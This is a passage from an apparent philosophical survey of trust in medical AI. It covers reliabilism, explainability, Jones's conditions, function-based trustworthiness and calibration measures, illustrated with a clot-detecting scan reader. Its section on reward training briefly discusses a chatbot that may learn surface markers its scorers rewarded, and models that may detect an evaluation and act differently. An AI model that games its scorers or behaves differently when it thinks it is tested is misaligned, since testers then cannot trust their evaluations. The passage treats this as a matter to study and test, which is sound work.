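Their other option, *computational reliabilism*, leaves the box closed. On this view, we are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if the algorithm is a reliable process, which means that it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not. That is far too low a bar for ruling out blood clots, so a hospital would have to set its own. The evidence for reliability comes from three kinds of indicator:

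- **Technical performance** covers accuracy and error rates, the methods used to validate the system, and the collection and handling of its data.
- **Scientific practice** covers the theories, principles and hypotheses that researchers have built into the algorithm or its data.
- **Scientific debate** covers the scrutiny that researchers, regulators and others give the outputs before they accept them.

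For instance, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI picked out the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some groups of patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. On the reliabilist view, this dispute helped establish what people could justifiably believe about the system's output, even though nobody examined how the system had produced it.

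These indicators require more than a record of correct answers. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that a system for judging criminality from faces would fail them however accurate it was, because experts do not think faces are a reliable sign of criminality. A reliabilist can therefore hold that accuracy alone does not justify trusting a system, without requiring an explanation of how the system works.

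Durán and Pozzi also raise two problems for this view. Suppose a generally reliable system tells one cancer patient that he is healthy. Under reliabilism, a system can make occasional errors and still count as reliable, but it is unclear whether his doctors may keep relying on it as before. A single error is weak evidence about the overall error rate, but it could be the first sign of a pattern, and an explanation might help the doctors find out whether it is. The second problem is that evaluators rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can carry too much weight. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few".

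### Whether an explanation is enough

Ferrario and Loi propose that an explanation fosters trust only if it gives the user a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the user to monitor the system less. The explanation must both help cause the belief and be a good reason for it. For example, a physician might stop checking a system that reads scans because a new feature lets her view summary statistics about its training data. The feature has increased her trust in the system without justifying it.

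Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations of an AI system are unlikely to meet either part of this condition. A coloured overlay concerns a single output and does not measure how often the system is right. Engineers have established ways of measuring that, none of which depends on explanations. They add that it would be unreasonable to check an explainable model less than an opaque one if it has passed only a few tests and the opaque one has succeeded on many more varied cases. As for monitoring, an overlay is best used to examine an output that looks suspicious. A physician who does this is checking the system, and for Ferrario and Loi trust means checking it little or not at all.

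You could object that engineers use explanations to find and fix errors, and that patients have good reason to trust a system corrected in this way. Ferrario and Loi reply that the explanations helped to produce a better model, but someone still has to test whether it is better. Once tests have shown that it is, it makes no difference to the physician how the engineers found the errors.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2023, argues that using explanations well and trusting a system require incompatible attitudes. To use an explanation well, a physician has to take a deliberative attitude and study it critically. To trust the system, she has to put questions about its reliability out of her mind. A hospital that wants its scan reader to be both explainable and trusted is asking her to do both. The paper suggests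 rethinking what trust and explainability involve, or giving the two tasks to different people. For example, a radiologist could study the overlays for the scans the system got wrong, while the night physician simply used its outputs.

The two attitudes also conflict less if the physician adopts them at different times. During her training she might notice that the overlays on children's scans often fall in odd places, and afterwards trust the system only with adults' scans. She would then be using the system better, even though it would be no more reliable.

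Ferrario and Loi do think explanations can help in this way when the object of trust is the physician and the AI together. They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then checks an explanation and sees that the pixels that mattered most lie far from the lesion. He concludes that they are probably unrelated to it and follows his own judgment. If explanations help doctors catch errors like this, patients have more reason to trust the pair. This also implies that some doctors using medical AI must not trust it completely if the public is to trust it.

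The dermatologist could be wrong about the pixels, because the surrounding skin might contain information that dermatologists have not learned to use. The explanation would then have led him to reject a correct diagnosis. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve people's decisions on balance. There is also a dispute about whether common explanation methods describe the system's reasoning at all. *Justifiability and AI* reports the criticism that methods which approximate a black box after it has produced its output merely rationalise that output.

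### Explanations and trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust. The user may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may expose a fault, or she may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system. For her trust to be warranted, it should fall when the explanation exposes a real fault.

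They therefore want designers to aim for trustworthiness first. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if:

- the system works properly in that context; and
- the person would be justified in believing that it does, if she came to believe it.

Explanations can help with the second condition, because understanding a system can justify a belief about how well it works. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

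But the oncologist could get the same justification from a careful validation study, without any explanation. And if the detector worked badly, even the best explanation wouldn't help with the first condition. So on this argument, explanations are useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for warranted trust.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, rejects both claims about explanations and argues that what people need is the ability to run a model at will. Shen distinguishes four levels of access:

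| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only to a limited extent |
| 2 | Can run the model at will but cannot see inside it |
| 3 | Can run the model at will and understand how it works inside |

Shen argues that level 2 is enough for evaluating trust. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as trust in a contract, which specifies the tasks and data on which the model should perform well. Anyone who can run the model on any task and any data can gather evidence about whether it will perform as the contract specifies. Similarly, heart patients check their own pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device.

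Shen argues that understanding a model without being able to run it is usually not enough to justify trusting it. You can sometimes trust a short program after reading its code, but engineers test larger programs even after reading them carefully. Doctors likewise want trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing.

The argument that level 2 is enough depends heavily on the definition of a contract. Anyone who wants a system to reach its decisions for acceptable reasons has to restate this as something measurable in its behaviour. Shen admits this is hard for some moral requirements but thinks researchers should attempt it. The physician also has only level 1 access, since she cannot feed the scan reader a thousand test images in the middle of the night. Shen's conclusion applies better to the people who evaluate the system on the physician's behalf.

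### Explanation as a search for common ground

The physician might never receive the explanation she needs, even if one exists. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* treats explanation as a search through what the explainer knows. The explainer has a network of concepts, some of which the listener shares. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a shared concept and connect the new one to it. In this model, both parties are honest and motivated, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any connection. The only difficulty is that the explainer doesn't know which concepts they share, and so has to try them one at a time.

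If every concept in the network connects to every other, an explanation takes N / (K + 1) attempts on average, where N is the number of concepts and K is the number that are shared. With 300 concepts, it takes 100 attempts if 2 are shared, 30 if 9 are shared, and 10 if 29 are shared, so the first few shared concepts make the most difference. The formula also implies that experts are harder to learn from, because a larger N means a longer search if K stays the same.

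The paper gives the example of an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system combines the outputs of many decision trees. This is a little like getting second opinions, which every doctor understands. But the engineer may not think of this comparison and may start with the mathematics instead. The consultation then ends before they reach anything the doctor can use.

Each failed attempt is also evidence that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose that at the start they consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt has an even chance of success, so its expected benefit is half that of a successful explanation. After one failure, the expected benefit of the next attempt falls to about a third. Once the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort of another attempt, stopping is rational, even though they may still share a concept they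 haven't found. People who are confident about how much they share will keep trying for longer.

The paper treats the fully connected network as the best case and concludes that real explanations are harder. But in one respect the model makes explanation harder than it really is, because the explainer gets no hints about the listener. A real engineer could ask the doctor what she knows about statistics, or what she does when colleagues disagree. The model proves that explanation can fail between honest, well-informed people, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

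If this happens at all often, requiring explanations would rule out trust in many systems that work. The paper concludes that people will have to trust some systems for their record in a particular domain, as they trust calculators. It argues that this is worse than having an explanation, because someone who accepts an answer without one cannot easily adapt it or teach it to others. It also warns that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones. Calling trust without explanations "inevitable" may still be too strong, since a physician who can't get an explanation can keep the patient in until a radiologist arrives instead of trusting the system.

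### The case for explanations from outcomes

Many critics of explainability appeal to outcomes. Alex John London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones could leave some patients undiagnosed. Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but argues that they are often a reason to favour explainability, because people can make inaccurate decisions even with an accurate AI system. A physician might overrule an AI scan reader when it is right, or stop paying attention because it is usually right. Buijsman cites experiments in which people made each of these mistakes. An explanation that made outputs easier to check could reduce both.

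Explanations can also help people correct mistakes afterwards. A patient who accepts all the facts behind a decision may still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Engineers need to know what caused a mistake to prevent it from happening again. Sometimes they can guess the cause from the output, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose this way. Buijsman concedes that hopes of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers still have few ways to change a network other than retraining it.

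This case is weakest in its evidence that explanations have these benefits. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have made little or no difference to people's decisions in experiments. They also did not help people predict what the system would do, so Buijsman concludes that these methods have not really explained the systems. That is a fair reading, but it means that we can learn little from most of the experiments about what a good explanation would do. Apart from a few studies with more encouraging results, the case depends largely on a comparison with human practice. People explain their decisions even though it takes effort, and they probably would not if it did not help.

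Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, we have no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate system that we can explain. Other philosophers argue for explanations on grounds that do not depend on results. Kate Vredenburgh, for instance, argues that people need explanations to speak up for their interests and to hold decision-makers to account. Those reasons would remain even if a system never made a mistake, so they are better understood as reasons of fairness than as conditions on warranted trust.

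Buijsman proposes making sure that people can explain the decision, even if they cannot explain the AI. One AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of a diagnosis. Doctors then reach a diagnosis from tests they understand, and they can explain it without mentioning the AI. A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough, and employees assess the rest without AI help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person why.

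This avoids much of the problem, but in the sepsis case the doctors still depend on the system to suggest the right tests. If it doesn't suggest a test that would have revealed the infection, they can explain their diagnosis but not why nobody ordered that test.

### The next case

The physician must decide whether to trust the scan reader on scans it has not read yet. An overlay on an earlier scan can guide her only if the system handles new scans in the same way, and she cannot tell from the overlay whether it does.

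Sometimes an explanation exposes a general pattern. Shen describes an image model that relied on spoons to identify chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will tend to make mistakes on pictures of spoons without sauce and sauce without spoons. But someone still has to test the model on such pictures to learn how often it fails, and it may have other weaknesses that this explanation did not expose.

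Track records have limits too. According to Shen, developers of early medical models often tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would perform well at another. The tests supported conclusions only about patients like those at the first hospital. If the physician's hospital buys a new scanner, the scan reader's record on the old one may not predict how well it reads images from the new one, even if the overlays still line up with the blood vessels. A trainee could tell her that he had never read images from the new machine.

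## Arguments over whether an AI system can meet the conditions

A trainee who warns the physician that he has never read images from the new scanner meets several of Jones's conditions. He is competent with the old images, he has kept track of where his competence ends, and he signals this limit because the physician is counting on him. Few philosophers deny that software can read scans competently. They disagree about whether it can monitor itself and signal its limits in a sense that matters for trust, and most of all about whether it can respond to the fact that someone is counting on it. Some conclude that nobody should trust AI. Others drop that last condition, replace it with something a machine can do, or assign it to the people who build and run the machine.

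### Motives and blame

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, whether trust depends on the trusted party's motives or on what that party owes the person who trusts it. An AI system has no goodwill toward patients because it has no motivation at all. It also cannot owe them anything. If it misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it makes no sense to blame the system, so people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital instead.

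Hatherley argues that patients cannot trust an AI system, but that this does little harm while the system is a tool like a stethoscope, because patients can trust the doctor who interprets its output. If the system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it. Hatherley worries that patients will then depend on something they cannot trust, and that their relationships with doctors will become shallower.

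The point about blame seems right for an AI system that reads scans. The point about motives depends more on which account of trust one accepts. Hatherley cites Jones's 1996 account, which requires goodwill, rather than her 2012 account, which requires only responsiveness. A system with no motivation would not meet the 2012 requirement either. But it is less clear that a system has no motivation when it is an AI agent pursuing a goal over many steps than when it is an image classifier.

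Critics of this kind of argument say that it assumes its conclusion. On their reading, Jones added responsiveness to competence because people can choose not to use a skill they have, as when an excellent driver doesn't turn up. Software makes no such choices, so the extra condition is unnecessary for machines, and anyone who applies it to them anyway has defined trust as something between people. Without that condition, a system is trustworthy to a user if it is competent and stays competent when circumstances change. We could then ask whether a taxi's driver is trustworthy without first finding out whether the driver is a person.

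The charge of circularity seems mistaken, since a premise that excludes machines doesn't by itself make an argument circular. Jones did not restrict trust to people, as her 1996 remark about machinery allowed for artificial agents. She also had a separate reason for requiring responsiveness, because people need a concept that identifies and encourages those who take account of being depended on. Moreover, software doesn't always use the competence it has, which can leave a user with much the same problem as someone whose driver did not turn up. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a language model may refuse a medical question because it lacks the knowledge, because its safety training makes it withhold what it knows, or because a filter removes the answer.

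### Reliability as consistent competence

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, but they think people who use it don't need it to be. On their view, trusting someone morally means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. They follow the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who holds that a rule becomes a norm for someone only if she feels its pull or understands it as a norm. A child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong is following a norm, whereas Jupiter is not when it moves according to the laws of physics. Dorsch and Deroy think a system that updates its model is more like Jupiter than like the child.

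Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare workers use when someone reports that a child may be mistreated. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved in the long term. If the score reaches a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a screener decides whether to investigate, using the score as one piece of information, so she needs to know when the score is wrong.

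If a morally perfect person produced the score instead, the screener would be no better at spotting wrong scores, because good character is no guide to which facts predict abuse. If the tool had emotions and reported that fear, rather than sadness, led to a score of 15 out of 20, she would have to work out why fear had mattered. An explanation of the score might help her, but a system can produce one without having feelings or understanding any norm.

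Dorsch and Deroy accept that moral trust is useful when we don't know how good someone is at a task. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time, with no evidence of their skill, because you know they will be careful for your sake. But Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to machine learning systems whose training data include the right answers. Developers can measure how reliable such a system is, so people don't need moral trust to make up for missing evidence.

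They define a reliable agent as one that tends to succeed at a task and would also succeed in relevant situations that have not come up. They call this *consistent competence*. Users of one decision tool, for example, thought it unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it again on the same case. To be consistently competent, they argue, a system must be able to:

1. take its own decisions as input, so that it can monitor them;
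2. build an internal model of those decisions;
3. compare its performance with that model;
4. produce an evaluation from the comparison and use it to control its behaviour;
5. take in the evaluation and use it to update the model;
6. reach its decisions through this whole process.

Psychologists use the term *procedural metacognition* for the ability to evaluate the quality of one's own information in order to regulate what one does next. It can work through feedback signals, without explicit thought about one's own mind. Dorsch and Deroy call machines with a similar structure "quasi-metacognitive" because it is unclear whether current systems have the causal reasoning that many experts consider part of cognition.

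A good partner also tells others how confident she is. Dorsch and Deroy therefore want the screening tool to give two scores, one for the case and one for how reliable the first score is. A screener should treat a score of 18 out of 20 differently at 80% confidence than at 20%. They also want the tool to explain the second score. For example, it might report that its confidence depends on a parent's recent drug charge and would fall to 20% without that charge. They reject moral trust but still want explanations to help people judge reliability.

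This proposal keeps Jones's conditions of competence, self-monitoring and signalling, and drops only responsiveness. But the argument that competence requires self-monitoring seems too strong, since a pocket calculator is consistently competent at arithmetic without monitoring itself. Self-monitoring matters for systems that sometimes fail, and for them a partial version may be enough. A system that reads scans, and whose developers fixed its parameters before release, can attach a probability to each output but cannot learn from its mistakes in the hospital. It learns only when the developers retrain it, so they complete the loop that Dorsch and Deroy describe.

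There is a more practical problem with the score they mention most, the F1-score, which they describe as a measure of a model's confidence. It combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the system's positive outputs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of actual positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a scan reader examines 1,000 scans, 100 of which show clots. It finds 90 of the clots and wrongly marks 30 clear scans as showing one. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1-score is about 0.82. The F1-score measures performance on the whole set, so it is the same for a sharp image and a blurred one, and the physician can't use it to decide which output to doubt. Distinguishing 80% from 20% confidence requires a separate estimate for each case. Dorsch and Deroy also mention class probabilities, which some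 algorithms calculate for every case, and their argument works much better with those.

### What a reliability score leaves open

Even a good score, like any track record, comes from cases that differ somewhat from the next one. A model that copes well with random noise can also still fail on images that someone has altered to fool it. Because every task is a little new, the gap that Dorsch and Deroy wanted to close never closes completely.

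Somebody also has to choose which score to show the physician. If clots are rare, a system that never reports one will have high accuracy, so a hospital that looks only at accuracy could buy a useless product. The physician has to depend on engineers, regulators or competition between companies to choose the right score. A defender of trustworthy AI could say that a system with moral understanding would help, since it would want her to have that score.

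But wanting that is not enough, because the system would also have to notice that the number was misleading, which takes self-monitoring rather than good character. Its motives would matter once it had noticed the problem and nobody had asked about it. A score on a screen is one of Jones's standing channels, and a good signaller overrides such a channel when it misleads people. Engineers can program a system to issue warnings they have thought of in advance, but Jones asks more of the trainee.

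General-purpose language models fall outside the limits that Dorsch and Deroy set for their claim. One person may use the same model to draft a poem, check a contract and ask about a rash, and a benchmark score gives only a rough idea of how well it will do any of these. Reliability scores are least useful for systems like these, whose limits are hardest to guess. Dorsch and Deroy think it is a bad idea to use AI for tasks it was not trained to do. That is sensible for a tool that screens reports of child abuse, but people use language models largely because they can handle tasks nobody specified beforehand.

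### Functions in place of motives

Dorsch and Deroy recommend calling AI "trustworthy" only when the word means more than "reliable". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, defend the notion of trustworthy AI but concede that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish trustworthy systems from merely reliable ones. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, try to draw this distinction without appealing to motives, by defining trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations.

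Kelp and Simion argue that AI systems can have obligations, which come from their functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should work even though it has no mind. AI systems have functions because designers gave them a purpose, or because people kept using and copying systems that did something useful. A system built to find clots in scans should therefore find them, and it is trustworthy at this to the degree that it is disposed to do so. The obligation holds only when the system is running normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device that nobody installs in a car hasn't failed in any obligation by guiding no one.

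The most serious objection is that a system could count as trustworthy for doing its job well even if it causes harm. J. Adam Carter's example is YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching. If it does that perfectly, it seems to count as fully trustworthy even if it spreads conspiracy theories. Carter considers limiting the account to functions of representing things accurately, such as identifying tumours, but then a program that writes useful code could not count as trustworthy either.

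Kelp and Simion accept that all kinds of function count. They reply that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. In the same way, a gangster who promptly carries out a killing his boss has ordered is a trustworthy gang member. The harm gives people a reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but on this view it does not affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

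The gangster example works only because it leaves out the person to whom he is trustworthy. Jones's definition of trustworthiness includes that person. The gangster's boss can count on him, but his victim cannot. Likewise, the recommender serves the company that earns money from advertisements, while the viewer who follows its suggestions may depend on it for something else, such as learning about vaccines. An account based on functions specifies what a system is for, which may not be what the user needs.

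Rune Nyrup tries to repair this by deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. A diagnostic system takes part in medicine, so the norms of good medicine would apply to it. Kelp and Simion object that the proposal would apply moral norms to too many things. Mechanical presses have taken over human roles in factories, but it seems implausible that this makes them subject to moral norms. Nyrup's proposal still seems closer to what the physician wants to know. She can use the norms of medicine to judge what the hospital should require of its scan reader, without claiming that the software has moral duties.

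Another critic, Dong-yong Choi, points out that people disposed to do more than duty requires seem more trustworthy than people who are not. Kelp and Simion answer with two nurseries that have identical records. If one also gives the children a sticker every week, parents may prefer it, but it is no more trustworthy. If one serves more fruit, it may be more trustworthy, but only because nurseries are obliged to feed children well. This reply is less convincing for medical software. Suppose a scan reader built only to find clots also flags a suspicious shadow on the lung. On Kelp and Simion's account, this makes it no more trustworthy unless finding shadows was part of its function. Yet when the trainee told the physician about the shadow, that was a good example of what trustworthy people do.

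### Trusting ropes and the ground

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* develops in detail the attitude that Baron thought suitable for AI. You trust the ground when you walk across a firm field thinking about other things. If the field is muddy and full of gopher holes, you test each step, and even when you put your weight on the mud, you rely on it without trusting it. The unquestioning attitude is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

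Philosophers often hold that we can trust only agents, because only agents can betray us. Nguyen replies that climbers speak of being betrayed by a rope, and earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. These reactions resemble what people feel when their own hands shake or their memory fails. When we stop questioning something, it becomes part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like our own. Nguyen does not claim that ropes deserve moral criticism, or that this unquestioning trust is the only kind.

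Nguyen argues that a climber's trust in a rope is not really trust in the company that made it. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, and the maker's good intentions do not settle that. Some machine learning systems also work in ways their builders do not understand. Both points apply to the scan reader. A conscientious developer is some reason to expect a good system, but little reason to expect it to work on a scanner the developer never saw.

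Nguyen's account explains what trust is but leaves open when it is warranted. Jones's conditions on self-monitoring and signalling help answer the second question. A rope gives little warning before it breaks, so climbers must inspect it regularly and trust it only as far as the last inspection supports. If an AI scan reader reliably interrupted the physician whenever an image was beyond its ability, she could reasonably stop questioning it the rest of the time.

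Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the dispute as a choice of which concept of trust people should use. The two sides classify some cases differently. If Kant's neighbours came to rely on his walks without thinking about it, they trusted him under Nguyen's account but only relied on him under Baier's. Viehoff compares how well the concepts separate trust from reliance, explain behaviour, fit people's emotional reactions and make sense of distrust. Viehoff thinks the choice would not matter if everyone shared one concept and knew what they meant by it.

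People use the word "trust" in different ways, and critics fear that talk of trusting AI will lead them to imagine that it has a mind. Viehoff does not find some of the most prominent arguments of this kind decisive, and points to a problem that the critics have missed. If trust applies only to agents, so does distrust, and people lose a way of criticising machines. A physician who says she distrusts the software that reads scans is giving a warning her colleagues will understand, and it would be strange to correct her because software has no will.

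### What a user needs from the system

Karnatak and colleagues ask what gives a particular user adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They start from *testimony*, the philosophers' term for learning from what others tell us. They adapt the standards for a good informant to language models, because people take in the models' fluent claims much as they take in a coworker's remarks. Philosophers commonly require good informants to be competent and *audience-oriented*, which means responsive to the situation, vulnerabilities and needs of the people who depend on them.

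A competent informant must get things right and also recognise the limits of her own reliability, an ability called *second-order competence*. Karnatak and colleagues derive their condition of *epistemic humility* from this. They divide audience-orientation into a practical part and a part about recognition. The practical part is that listeners must be able to judge what they hear. The philosopher Edward Craig argued that a good informant must show some detectable sign that she is worth believing, which yields the condition of *epistemic access*. The second part is that a good informant must recognise that her listeners know things themselves, which yields *resistance to epistemic injustice*. The term "epistemic injustice" comes from work by Miranda Fricker and others on how prejudice leads people to discount what someone knows.

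Each condition has two or three parts:

| Condition | Property | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | Actionable limitation-signalling | Tell users what to do about a limitation, as well as that it exists |
| Humility | Interactional humility | Keep its warnings in place when users ask for confirmation, object or add information |
| Access | Verifiable link between claim and evidence | Let users check that a source supports the specific claim |
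| Access | Inspectable retrieval | Let users see why it selected those sources |
| Access | Contestability | Let users challenge and correct an output |
| Resistance to injustice | Equal credibility weighting | Give the same information the same weight whatever a name or other sign suggests about someone's identity |
| Resistance to injustice | Recognitional adequacy | Take seriously the needs of people without professional standing |

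Karnatak and colleagues do not require the system to have beliefs or intentions, only that its outputs function as if it were humble, open to checking and respectful of what users know. In Jones's terms, they keep self-monitoring and signalling, take accuracy for granted, and replace responsiveness with behaviour that fits the user's needs. Interactional humility is a useful addition to Jones's account because a trainee can signal his limits and then withdraw the signal. He might say he is unsure about a scan, then call it clear because the physician sounds impatient.

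Karnatak and colleagues also argue that a system must pass a threshold on every condition, however well it does on the others. A system might be open about its uncertainty and easy to check but draw on sources that ignore what some group of people know. Better confidence estimates would not fix that. Averaging the three scores would hide the failure, so evaluators should report each condition separately. The right threshold for each condition depends on the users and the stakes, and Karnatak and colleagues leave it to be settled for each deployment.

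The examples show that a system can fail in three different ways, but not quite that each failure removes a user's grounds for relying on an output. Suppose a chatbot gives doctors fuller answers than it gives patients with the same problem. This is unfair to the patients and may leave them without help they need. But a doctor who has checked the chatbot's answers for years may still have excellent grounds to rely on the answer she gets. Resistance to epistemic injustice therefore seems better as a condition for a system to be trustworthy toward everyone who depends on it than as a condition for each person to rely on it. The access condition raises a similar doubt, because if Baron is right about track records, a physician can have adequate grounds to rely on a system that reads scans even if she cannot inspect its evidence.

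Karnatak and colleagues also describe *misinformed deference*, in which users pay close attention to a system's signals of reliability, but the signals are wrong. A colleague may help a careless user by telling her to slow down and check the confidence score. But if the score is misleading, checking it carefully makes a mistake more likely. A system that gives misleading signals can therefore be worse than one that gives none.

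The positions divide up Jones's conditions as follows.

| Position | Competence | Self-monitoring | Signalling | Responsiveness to being counted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust requires motives | AI can have it | Not at issue | Not at issue | Required, and AI lacks it |
| Robust competence is enough | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped, as a condition meant for people |
| Reliability with scores | Kept | Kept, as an analogue of metacognition | Kept, as a score for each output | Dropped |
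| Function-based obligations | Kept, as a disposition to do what the system is for | Kept if it is part of the function | Kept if it is part of the function | Replaced by obligations that come from the function |
| Humility, access and resistance to injustice | Taken for granted | Kept, as humility | Kept, as humility and access | Replaced by behaviour that fits users' needs |
| Trust in the people around the system | Kept for the system | Left open | Left open | Assigned to people and institutions |

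### Responsiveness and reward

An AI scan reader that receives only images cannot respond to being counted on. It processes a scan from a research archive the same way as one from a patient waiting to go home. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) uses Jones's account of what trust is for to argue that narrow AI systems like this are not fit objects of trust, but that animals and institutions might be, because they could respond to being counted on.

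A chatbot is a harder case, because users tell it about their situation. Suppose someone asks about a drug dose and adds, "I have to decide tonight," and the chatbot replies more carefully than it otherwise would. Developers train many such systems by reward, which means that people or other models score the outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the scorers preferred careful answers to messages like this one, the chatbot may have learned to be careful when someone depends on it, or it may instead have learned to be careful when certain words appear. In the second case, it resembles the frightened trainee, who attended to the physician's expectations only as a sign of what might provoke her.

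Training by reward does not by itself show that the second description is correct. Jones allows that very different backgrounds can explain why people give weight to someone's dependence, and adults teach children to do so partly with praise. What matters is what the person responds to now. Likewise, a chatbot's training explains how it came to behave as it does, but the chatbot is usually no longer being scored when a patient uses it. But scorers could reward only what they could see, so the system may have learned to respond to the visible signs of dependence instead of dependence itself.

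Testers can try to distinguish a system that responds to dependence from one that has learned a verbal marker of it. In one conversation, a nurse never says that anything depends on the answer, but she has pasted in tonight's medication chart for a named patient. In another, a novelist asks about the same drug and has a character say "I have to decide tonight". A system that responds to dependence should take more care with the nurse, while one that has learned a verbal marker will take more care with the novelist. Testers could also adapt Jones's own test, which removes the threat while the dependence remains, by checking whether the system is just as careful when nothing suggests that anyone will score its answer. This is difficult with models that can detect an evaluation.

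Passing such tests would meet the as-if standard of Karnatak and colleagues, but it would not satisfy Hatherley, or Dorsch and Deroy, who think acting for the right reasons takes more than the right pattern of behaviour. The result would matter to a patient whichever side is right, because a system that has learned only a marker will fail when she describes her situation in words the scorers never saw.

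### Responsiveness in developers and hospitals

If a machine cannot respond to being counted on, perhaps the people around it can. Hatherley already directs blame toward them. According to Viehoff, the philosopher Philip Nickel takes a middle position, that a doctor does trust a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion and expects it to serve its purpose, but that any blame for a failure belongs to its designer. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song's reply to the function-based account, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions involved with it.

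The scan reader's designers, for example, would know that physicians send patients home at night when it reports no clot. They would therefore set it to miss as few clots as possible, even though it would raise more false alarms and some patients would stay overnight unnecessarily. The hospital might pay for a radiologist to be on call for scans that the system marks as uncertain. The designers and the hospital would then be treating the physician's dependence as a compelling reason, as Jones requires.

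Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. For example, a system that reads scans might work less well for patients from a small minority because each hospital that supplied data had treated only a few of them. Goodwill toward patients in general is therefore not enough, and someone has to be responsible for finding out which patients the system serves badly.

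Designers and hospital managers also respond to the physician in advance, as one of many future users, and are not there when she opens a scan. The trainee could notice that she was about to send a patient home and stop her. Developers can make the software interrupt her too, but only if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong about that image.

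## Formal measures of self-monitoring and honest signalling

Testers check whether a scan reader can make this estimate by running it on scans whose answers they know. For each scan they record p, the confidence the system attached to its output, and y, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Most measures of self-monitoring compare these two lists.

### Calibration error

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with how often it succeeds, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. Testers usually measure departures from this with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right outputs, and average the gaps:

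ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of cases in a bin, and N is the total number of cases. A system that reports 95% confidence on every scan and is right on 90% of them has a calibration error of 0.05.

The calibration error depends on how the bins are chosen. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, so the top bin runs from about 93% to 100%. Suppose a scan reader reports 94% confidence on half its scans and 99% on the other half, but is right on 99% of the first half and 94% of the second. It is more confident on the half where it is less accurate. Yet all the scans fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 96.5%, so the calibration error is 0. Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would hold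 fewer scans, and chance differences would start to look like miscalibration.

Even a correct, low calibration error can give the physician very little information. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two scan-reading systems that each got 900 of the same 1,000 scans right. System A reports 90% confidence every time, while System B reports 97% on 800 scans and 62% on the other 200, and is right at exactly those rates.

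| | Scans | Reported confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| B, more confident group | 800 | 97% | 776 |
| B, less confident group | 200 | 62% | 124 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but A reports the same confidence for every scan, equal to its average accuracy, so the physician learns nothing from it about the scan in front of her. B's confidence varies from scan to scan, so when it reports 62%, she has good reason to wake a radiologist.

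### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. An output given with complete certainty adds 0 to the sum if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. System A adds 0.1² = 0.01 for each of its 900 right outputs and 0.9² = 0.81 for each of its 100 wrong ones, for an average of 0.090. System B averages 0.0291 on its more confident scans and 0.2356 on the others, or 0.0704 overall.

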